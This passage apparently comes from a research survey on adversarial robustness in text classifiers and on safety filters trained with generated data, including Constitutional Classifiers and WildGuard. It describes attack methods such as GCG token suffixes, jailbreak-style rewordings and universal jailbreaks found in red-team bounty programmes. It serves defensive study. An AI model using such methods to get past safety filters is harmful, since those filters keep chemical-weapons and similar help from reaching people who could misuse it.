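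People would then have to check the labels. In *TCAB*, five workers judged each of 5,581 attacked texts. Here, raters would label the successful attacks without seeing the originals. Some unattacked reviews would be mixed in to measure the raters' ordinary error rate. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends also asking whether the change preserves the meaning, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words. Researchers should report robust accuracy with and without the texts whose true label changed. Otherwise a classifier that treats "amateurish" and "enthusiastic" as equivalent could score higher than one that distinguishes them.

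The test set should also be larger than usual. Yoo and Qi, Dong and colleagues, and Li and colleagues each attacked 1,000 texts. Two equally robust classifiers with accuracies near 50% can easily differ by 4 points by chance when tested on separate samples of that size. A gain of 6 points, as in the first image experiments, would stand out, but the difference between generated and real data could be much smaller. For the 28-layer CIFAR-10 network, a million generated images came within about 2 points of 500,000 real ones. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 5,000 texts per classifier, or fewer if every classifier is attacked on the same texts.

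## What experiments with generated text have found

Nobody appears to have published the text version of the image experiment, which would add ordinary generated text to adversarial training and then attack the finished classifier, though a small or recent study may exist. Some researchers have instead trained classifiers on ordinary generated text, without adversarial training, and tested them on difficult or attacked inputs. Others have generated text that imitates attacks.

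Gains from training on text that imitates attacks are harder to interpret than gains from generated images. Generated images carry no information about the attacker, because PGD attacks the training images in the same way with or without them, so the improvement must come from having more images. Text that imitates attacks adds examples too, but it also shows the classifier what an attacker is likely to write. Separating the two effects requires comparing it with ordinary text from a similar generator.

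### Ordinary text from a language model

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, came closest to the design of the image experiments. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Their classifier and generator were both versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and they trained both on MultiNLI, a standard set of about 390,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. Given a label, the generator produced a matching pair. It made 1.8 million usable pairs, but the largest training set contained only 73,080 of them.

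The harder test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose classifiers that assume a premise implies any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. This shortcut usually works in MultiNLI but often fails in HANS, as with "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". Zhang and Pavlick expected generated pairs to strengthen the shortcut. Complete overlap was more common among generated implications, at 3.9% compared with 1.6% in MultiNLI, but the shortcut was hardly more reliable. About 92% of generated pairs with complete overlap were implications, compared with 90% of such pairs in MultiNLI.

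Zhang and Pavlick started with six classifiers, trained on amounts of MultiNLI ranging from none to all of it, and trained each further on either generated pairs or the same number of original pairs. For classifiers with little earlier training, a large enough generated set improved ordinary accuracy about as much as original pairs did. In most settings, original pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than generated pairs did. The pattern they had predicted, in which ordinary accuracy rises while HANS accuracy falls, appeared clearly for only one of the six classifiers.

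Of the six classifiers, only the one trained on all of MultiNLI resembles those in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The generator had also learned from the full set, so its pairs gave the other five classifiers information from examples they had never seen. For the classifier trained on the full set, extra pairs of either kind did little to improve ordinary accuracy, and accuracy on HANS dropped noticeably, though not steadily, as generated pairs were added. This result is discouraging but far from decisive, because HANS is a fixed test rather than an attack, there was no adversarial training, and the generated set was less than a fifth the size of the original, far smaller in proportion than the sets of generated images.

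In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) got a much better result from the same starting data by choosing which examples to imitate. They trained a classifier on MultiNLI and selected the quarter of pairs on which its confidence in the right answer varied most between passes through the data. For each of these pairs, they found four similar ones with the same label and gave all five to GPT-3, a large language model, as a pattern to continue. In one original pair, a 5% chance that a part is free of defects implies a 95% chance that it has one. From this pair and the four similar ones, GPT-3 produced a pair in which 1% of seats were vacant and 99% were occupied.

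The team then scored each new pair $x$ by

$$\sigma(x) = \max_{y}\; \mathrm{std}_{e}\big(p_e(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $p_e(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier, as saved after pass $e$, assigns to label $y$. If four saved versions put the probability of an implication at 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.29. If all four say about 0.9, it is close to zero. The team kept the half with the highest scores, and two crowdworkers labelled each remaining pair. They could also revise or discard pairs, and in the end about 3.5% of the 107,885 pairs in the dataset contained a human revision.

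A classifier trained on this set did better on all eight test sets from other sources than one trained on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. The improvement was 11% on HANS and 9% on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a collection of pairs that people wrote to fool earlier classifiers. This is good evidence that text GPT-3 generates by imitating difficult ordinary examples, rather than attacks, can improve accuracy on human attacks.

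This result is weaker evidence for the mechanism behind the image result. The new training set was smaller than the one it replaced, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. The choice of examples based on cases where a classifier's predictions had varied, the human labels, and GPT-3's training on a vast amount of outside text could each have contributed. The classifier trained on the new set had no adversarial training, and the ANLI attacks were designed against other models, so its resistance to new attacks is unknown.

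### Attacks on classifiers trained with extra text

*WANLI* used human labels throughout, and *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (2024) suggests how much checking labels can matter. Participants used an inspection tool to pick out synthetic texts with correct labels. The researchers trained classifiers on these texts and on random samples of similar size, then ran 100 automatic attacks on each classifier. On tweets, checking lowered the average attack success rate from 50% to 34%, and each of the seven participants' selections did better than the random sample. On film reviews, the rate fell only from 61% to 59%, and four of the eight participants' selections did better. With 100 attacks per classifier, chance can easily move a single result by 5 points, so only the result for tweets is convincing. Both classifiers in each comparison were trained on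 synthetic text, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding such text to real text helps.

Training on altered text can make a classifier more accurate on ordinary text without making it more resistant to attacks. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) tested classifiers trained with transformed versions of existing texts. Topic classifiers became more robust. Sentiment classifiers became about 5% more accurate on average but no more robust to three attacks. Among the sentiment classifiers, accuracy and robustness were negatively correlated (−0.28).

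In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared a broader range of changes to training data. They trained natural language inference classifiers on SNLI and question-answering models on Natural Questions, a set of questions with passages that contain the answers. They then added other real datasets, added copies of the training text altered by EDA, or removed 90% of the data by filtering out easy examples. EDA is a rule-based method that makes small edits such as replacing words with synonyms. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on test text after six kinds of preset alteration, including swapped characters and substituted words.

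| Training data | Same dataset | Other datasets | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: SNLI | 89.6% | 61.7% | 79.7% |
| plus MultiNLI | 87.8% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| plus altered copies | 87.2% | 63.1% | 80.0% |
| hardest 10% only | 62.6% | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Questions: Natural Questions | 63.8% | 32.9% | 59.5% |
| plus five real datasets | 65.1% | 42.7% | 61.0% |
| plus altered copies | 63.8% | 32.4% | 60.5% |
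| hardest 10% only | 49.6% | 21.4% | 47.4% |

Adding five real datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar questions by almost 10 points, but accuracy on altered questions rose by only 1.4 points, about the same as the 1.3-point gain on unaltered ones. The model was therefore slightly more accurate overall but not noticeably harder to fool. An attack that searches for a successful change needed only slightly more queries, 22.0 on average instead of 19.6.

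Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering significantly hurts robustness, but the table supports a milder conclusion. Filtering the training sets made the models much worse in general, and on both tasks it lowered accuracy on altered text by less than it lowered accuracy on the original test text.

These small gains don't rule out a larger effect under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, extra photographs improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training. In a test on handwritten digits, Gokhale and colleagues found that adding a second real dataset did not improve robustness. Their most robust classifier came from a method that searches for changes that raise the loss and trains on the changed images.

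### Training on word substitutions

In the simplest experiments with attack data, researchers run an attack, train on its output and measure resistance to the same attack. *CAT-Gen* (2020) describes an attack that uses controlled text generation to make broader changes than word substitution. Training on its output improved accuracy on held-out CAT-Gen attacks much more than training on two narrower attacks did, and accuracy on the narrower attacks stayed high. The held-out texts had all fooled the original classifier, and the researchers generated no new ones against the retrained classifiers, so the result shows that the classifiers learned to recognise a type of attack, but not how well they would resist an attacker who adapts.

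Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, provide a useful control in the form of random changes. They measured how often a single word can change a classifier's answer. For a word $w$,

$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in D^+ : f(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x'\in S(x,w)\}\big|}{|D^+|}$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of training texts that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, and $S(x,w)$ contains every version of $x$ with one word replaced by $w$. If replacing one word with "online" can make the classifier label 300 of 1,000 business stories as technology news, the κ of "online" on the 1,000 stories is 0.3. The team defines a classifier's robustness, ρ, as 1 minus the average κ of every word in its vocabulary.

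For a BERT classifier of film reviews, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each change the predicted label of at least 12.4% of the reviews. For news stories, the figure was 6.5%. These numbers overstate the weakness, because κ also counts substitutions that actually reverse a review's verdict. The team's attack uses the 50 words with the highest κ and also checks similarity and fluency. Human raters judged that it preserved the original label 93% of the time on film reviews and 87% on news, compared with 69% and 80% for TextFooler.

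The defence continues training on texts with one word changed. In half of each batch, the changes follow the gradient towards a misclassification. The other half mixes original texts with texts in which the new word is random or typical of a different class. No language model writes new texts for this training, although the paper's subtitle refers to LLMs. The attack success rates in the table are averages over two sets of film reviews, one of news stories and one of hate speech. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

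| Additional training | Attack success, BERT | Attack success, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 85.6% |
| Random substitutions | 79.4% | 85.1% |
| A2T | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Xu and colleagues' defence | 57.2% | 64.5% |

Random word substitutions also give the classifier more varied text, but they produced about a quarter of the defence's improvement for BERT and almost none of it for DistilBERT. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing words that an attacker would choose. Some of the gain carried over to three other attacks, whose success rates fell in 20 of 24 comparisons.

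Inserting class-specific words risks making the training labels wrong. A negative film review may no longer be negative after the trainer inserts a typically positive word, but it keeps its "negative" label. On the training reviews, ρ reached 99.8%, so almost no single word could change BERT's answer, including words that should. Clean accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 87.5%, perhaps because few ordinary reviews depend on one word. Testing the classifier on pairs of reviews that differ by one decisive word would show whether it has become too insensitive.

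### Questions written to fool a model

Bartolo and colleagues let people attack the finished models and found a larger improvement against these attacks. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), they extended AdversarialQA, a set of 30,000 training questions that crowdworkers had written to defeat the older BiDAF model and the stronger BERT and RoBERTa. The answer to each question appears word for word in an accompanying passage.

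The team fine-tuned BART, a language model that rewrites or completes text, to generate a question from a passage and a chosen answer. The training questions came from AdversarialQA and from SQuAD, a standard set of ordinary questions. Six question-answering models then answered each generated question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the team kept the question and answer unchanged. If the models gave other answers but at least two of those matched, the team replaced the intended answer with the matching one. It discarded the remaining questions.

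RoBERTa was trained first on 314,811 generated questions and then on the human-written ones. To test it, the team randomly assigned crowdworkers to one of four models and paid them a bonus for every valid question the model got wrong. An expert checked the successful attacks.

| Training questions | Share of crowdworkers' questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 17.6% |
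| plus 314,811 generated | 8.8% |
| plus 1.5 million more, on new passages | 12.3% |

The generated questions halved the rate at which people fooled the model, although the model had already trained on all the AdversarialQA questions that the generator learned from. This resembles the image result, with BART's pretraining as a source of outside information. Adding another 1.5 million questions to the first 314,811 raised the rate from 8.8% to 12.3%, although it slightly improved average accuracy on questions from other datasets. People tested only one trained model for each recipe, so the difference may partly reflect chance, but there is no sign of the steady improvement that more images bring.

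An earlier experiment in the same work compares ordinary and attack-like questions directly. The team trained RoBERTa only on generated questions, using 87,598 each time, and varied the questions that BART had learned from. The scores below are F1, which measures how well the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer.

| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
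|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from SQuAD | 86.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| Generated from SQuAD | 82.6 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| Generated from questions that fooled BiDAF | 80.4 | 43.8 | 32.5 |
| Generated from SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 84.7 | 44.1 | 28.8 |

Training on generated questions that imitated questions that had fooled BiDAF, rather than ordinary ones, raised scores by more than 10 points on questions that had fooled the two stronger models. The amount of generated text was the same, so the gain came from exposure to attack-like questions. Training on ordinary generated questions gave worse results than training on human-written ones in every column, whereas DDPM images alone had trained a more robust classifier than the original photographs. This comparison puts text at some disadvantage, because BART learned from only 10,000 SQuAD questions, while the human training set had about 87,600.

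Correcting the answers had a similarly large effect. In another comparison, with roughly 530,000 to 570,000 generated questions, the six-model check raised F1 from 32.8 to 44.6 on questions that had fooled RoBERTa. CIFAR-10 networks were much less sensitive to labelling errors.

### Imitating human attacks on inference and hate speech

Sinha and colleagues tested whether training a classifier on attacks generated from one round of human attacks would help it against later rounds. They used ANLI, a dataset built in three rounds, with people attacking a stronger classifier each time. They started with BERT-Large trained on MultiNLI, SNLI and the 16,900 human attacks from round 1. T5 then generated more attacks by one of two methods. In direct imitation, T5 was trained to write hypotheses like the human attackers' when given a premise and a label. The other method, ICE, adds a small classifier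 that takes T5's internal activations as input and adjusts them at each word so that the text keeps its intended label.

ICE mostly recombines phrases from earlier attacks. For example, it combined human-written text about population growth in Nassau County and about a resort called Crystal Mountain into the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

| Text added to training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
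|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler attacks on round 1 | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack on round 1 | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation of ordinary pairs | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| ICE, from ordinary pairs | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of round 1 | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE, from round 1 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on imitated human attacks raised accuracy on all three rounds, including the two that neither BERT nor T5 had seen. Further training on the round-1 attacks alone did not produce this gain. Sinha and colleagues say that methods that don't learn from human attacks degrade robustness. This is clearly true for round 1, where accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points. The effect is mixed on the later rounds, where ICE with ordinary pairs did slightly better than no added text. But guessing among the three possible labels would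 get about a third right, so 33.7% and 33.5% are no better than chance.

The two ICE rows are the closest test of exposure against quantity, because they use the same method and differ only in source. Imitating attacks gave almost 10 points more on round 2, so exposure clearly matters. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether ordinary generated text can relieve a shortage of data, because BERT already had several hundred thousand ordinary pairs but only 16,900 human attacks. Generated text may help most when it resembles the kind of example that is scarce.

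T5 had to be trained on some human attacks to generate useful pairs, but not on all of them. With 10,000 generated pairs in each case, BERT's accuracy on round 2 was 27.8% when T5 had been trained on 100 human attacks, 36.5% with 1,024 and 39.1% with all 16,900. BERT was trained on the full set of human attacks each time.

Label errors had a surprisingly small effect. In a check of 100 examples per method, only 39% of the direct imitations had the right label, compared with 78% for ICE and 51% for TextFooler, yet direct imitation still added 6.6 points on round 2. This is hard to reconcile with the question answering results, where correcting the answers helped a lot. Neither team tested the effect of label errors by changing only the labels on the same texts.

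On hate speech, the gains were mostly confined to the kind of attack the generator had seen. The measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. Direct imitation of round-2 attacks raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on that round. On rounds 3 and 4, direct imitation lowered AUC slightly, and ICE raised it by only 0.02, about the size of the standard error.

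Both tasks used attacks that people had written against other classifiers. Nobody wrote attacks against the improved classifiers, so these results are weaker evidence than the live test in question answering. Training on imitated attacks also reduced accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI and SNLI pairs.

### Larger models

A larger language model has usually learned more from its pretraining text, so it might need fewer examples to become robust. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (FAR.AI, 2024; ICML 2025). They used classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights. The classifiers learned from 20,000 examples per task, and the tasks included detecting spam and classifying IMDB reviews.

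The main attack was greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text, uses gradients to find promising replacements for individual tokens, and keeps the best one at each step. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Robustness differed less with size in the Qwen2.5 family. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to Qwen2.5's huge pretraining set, much of it written by larger models. That would be an indirect benefit of generated text, but they did not test this explanation.

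Each round of adversarial training added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, when the pool held only 1,000 attacked texts, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size. Larger models reached a given attack success rate in fewer rounds but needed more computation. They did not gain proportionally more from the training, and those that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

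The classifiers also became robust to other suffixes, including those from BEAST, a weaker attack. When the added tokens came 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, but small models kept much less. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start. Adversarial training had apparently taught the classifiers to discount odd text near the end.

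Attackers still had the advantage at each model size. If the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice its previous computation to maintain a 2% success rate. This advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse, but they are extrapolating from one kind of defence against attacks that add a few tokens.

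### Whether the image effect carries over

The best argument that the effect carries over to text comes from two findings about scarce examples. BART and T5 learned from human attacks, and the text they generated made a question-answering model and a classifier, respectively, more robust. Both models had already trained on the same attacks, so exposure alone can't explain the improvement. T5 was also no stronger than the classifier it helped. As with images, using a generator got more out of a fixed set of examples than training on them directly did.

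*WANLI* extends the argument to text that does not imitate attacks. Its gain on ANLI came without adversarial training, where generated images usually help robustness least. The weak results for ordinary text from Zhang and Pavlick and from Gokhale and colleagues also came without adversarial training, so they don't rule out a larger benefit from combining the two.

Howe and colleagues' results count against the effect carrying over to text, because they cast doubt on whether text classifiers have the data shortage that generated images relieve. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks resist attacks on their training images but fail on about half the test images when attacked. The text classifiers learned from 20,000 examples and a small pool of attacks, yet attacks on new texts succeeded less than 5% of the time, so more ordinary text could hardly help. The classifiers lacked training on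 attack tokens in other positions, which more generated reviews or emails would not provide.

This objection is strongest for attacks that add a short string, which a classifier can learn to ignore. Synonym attacks leave more room for improvement, since many still succeed after adversarial training. Ordinary generated text could help there, because a classifier can't ignore the words that carry a review's meaning. There is also room for improvement against paraphrases and human attacks, but text that imitates attackers did better in the direct comparisons on human attacks.

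## Safety filters trained on generated text

Companies that run chatbots already train safety filters on large amounts of generated text and then pay people to attack them. These filters are text classifiers that read users' requests and a language model's replies and block forbidden content. An attack that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. The attacker can write anything, at any length and in any language, as long as the model's reply is still useful.

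### From written rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. The process starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that name forbidden and allowed kinds of content. For example, the rules on chemical weapons forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry and household products.

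A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Each example takes its label from the category used to prompt it, much as an image from a class-conditional generator takes its label from the class requested.

Language models then add variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples, changing the standing instructions at the start of the chat, and rewriting some requests in the style of known jailbreaks. They also combine these changes. A harmless question about cleaning products can therefore appear in several languages and styles, always labeled "harmless".

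The team also adds harmless requests and replies from outside contractors, so the training set is not entirely generated. The 2025 system has two filters, both fine-tuned language models. One checks the request, and the other scores the reply as it appears and can stop it partway through.

### Tests of the 2025 system

The first test used a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impractical.

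Sharma and colleagues then built filters that used less compute and covered only chemical weapons, with more training data, more kinds of rewording and a much longer list of allowed topics. In a test on about 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. More than half of the attempts used kinds of rewording that were not in the training data. However, the attempts came from a process similar to the one that produced the training data, so this test is weaker evidence than attacks by people.

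The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant. Specialists would notice the filters more, since the filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

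Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the research, reports that people defeated a system of this kind in a week-long public trial in February 2025. The 339 people who got past at least one of the trial's eight questions together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader to tell them when they had succeeded, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week instead of repairing weaknesses as they appeared.

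### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate filters with an exchange filter, which judges a reply together with the request that led to it. To save compute, they then added a first filter that needs less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange filter. In the final version, the first filter is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already produces internally while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation.

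The probe has to judge a reply before it is complete, but each generated training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful example may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat these as suspicious too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position $t$ in the text its own weight in the loss:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

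Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's harmfulness score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. If the score in a harmful example is −4 in the opening and 3 in a later passage, a position in the later passage has about 1,100 times the weight of one in the opening, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless example, any position with a high score dominates the loss, which discourages false alarms.

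The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Computing power is relative to the first row, the team's rebuild of the 2025 system.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
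| Separate filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Its vulnerability rate is the lowest of the four, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the first system's rate, that many queries would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate, which is better evidence of progress. The comparison is still rough because the guarded models, some of the questions and the rewards also changed. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for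 the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds about 1% to computation and reduces wrongful refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 system in the table, the reduction is only about a third.

Little of this progress seems to come from more generated text. The exchange filter in the second row is the same kind of model as the old request filter and was trained the same way, but it also reads the reply, and it had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query.

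### Open filters on unfamiliar prompts

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training data, but some open filters come with theirs. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) published a filter from the Allen Institute for AI along with its 86,759 training examples. Of these, 75,380 (87%) contain generated text. The rest are real users' requests and human-written examples from existing safety datasets.

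GPT-4 wrote many of the harmless requests, including some that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The team collected jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and had a model apply two to seven of them to each plain request, harmful or harmless, to produce attack-like versions. GPT-4 also checked the labels, and in a sample of 500 examples its harmfulness judgments agreed with those of human annotators on 92% of requests and 82% of replies.

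Rao and colleagues report that WildGuard lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4% when it screened a model's conversations. Humans labeled the team's own test set, but its texts come from the same generation process as most of the training data. They also tested it on ten public test sets, a broader check, although later filters may have trained on such sets.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. WildGuard came second overall, with 82.8%. No filter scored above about 50% on the new prompts.

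Scores on the two sets of prompts are not directly comparable, because 135 of the new prompts are harmful and only 10 harmless, while roughly 40% of the public ones are harmless. A filter that let everything through would score about 40% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. But this difference can't explain Qwen3Guard's result. Even if it judged every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught at least 84% of the harmful ones, compared with at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

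Young suspects that the filters had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, and the test can't separate the two explanations. Young also didn't compare filters by how much generated text they had trained on. The results are good evidence that some leading filters do badly on unfamiliar requests, but they don't show that generated data is the cause.

*HarmAug* (2024) tests the effect of adding generated text more directly. It trains a small filter to reproduce a large filter's judgments on an existing labelled dataset. With that dataset alone, the small filter does worse than larger ones, partly because the harmful requests in it are too similar. When the training data also included harmful requests written by a language model, a filter with 435 million weights matched filters with more than 7 billion on F1, a score lowered by both missed harmful texts and false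 alarms. It used less than a quarter of their computation.

This is close to the image recipe, except that the language model was trained on far more than the filter's dataset. F1 also measures ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to an attacker who adapts.

### Amount, variety and resemblance to attacks

The closest match to the image scaling curves is a set of experiments by Sharma and colleagues. They trained filters based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model, on different fractions of the generated data and measured the share of harmful examples each filter caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. This share rose substantially with more data, and larger filters did better with the same amount of data. Sharma and colleagues did not fit a formula to these results, so they don't estimate a ceiling like the one near 90% for CIFAR-10.

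A separate experiment varied the number of transformations, which are the translations and rewordings that the team applied to each example. Every filter apparently trained on the same amount of text, a quarter of the full set, so variety rather than quantity seems to explain the improvement from using more transformations. But some transformations imitate jailbreaks, so the experiment can't show whether the filters benefited from more varied language in general or from training on text like what attackers write. That distinction mattered most in the question-answering and inference experiments.

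The largest effect came from generated examples of allowed content. When Sharma and colleagues left them out, robustness fell by more than 40%, even though the contractors' harmless texts stayed in the training set. Robustness here depends on the threshold for blocking. A filter that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry must use a lenient threshold to avoid refusing students, which lets more attacks through. The filter learns the boundary between allowed and harmful content from the generated examples, while most of the contractors' texts were probably too far from that boundary to help. Leaving out the generated examples also made the training set smaller, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

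Examples can also be too close to the boundary between harmless and forbidden content. A language model invented new attacks for the prototype, and adding them to the training set improved the filters. Sharma and colleagues left this source out when training the later chemical-weapons filters because its supposedly harmless examples resembled forbidden content too closely to be labeled reliably. They also warn that poor imitations of attacks can make a filter worse, and recommend checking that each generated attack works on an unguarded model. They based some of this advice on experience rather than controlled tests.

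Cunningham and colleagues trained their linear probe on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that more examples did not improve it. A linear probe can learn only one weight for each internal number, so it probably runs out of capacity early, as the smallest image networks did. The result is therefore weak evidence about the larger filters. The probe performed similarly whether its labels came from the generation process or from the scores of a filter based on a larger Claude model, so labels don't seem to be the main weakness of this training set.

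None of these experiments compares generated text with an equal amount of real text. *BARRED* (2026), which proposes a way to train filters from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples, notes that earlier work mixed generated text with curated safety data. It says the two main obstacles to using generated text alone are too little variety and wrong labels. *UniGuard* (2026), whose training data includes generated records of AI agents at work, cautions that such records may reflect the biases of the model that wrote them and may not represent real systems.

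Anthropic could run the missing comparison between real and generated attacks, because its reward programmes have produced a large collection of real ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from participants whose attempts had never been used in training. Anthropic could train one filter on real attacks from some participants and another on the same number of generated attacks, with the same harmless examples for both. New participants would then attack each filter. A third filter, trained on plain generated requests that don't imitate jailbreaks, would show how much of the benefit comes from ordinary text.
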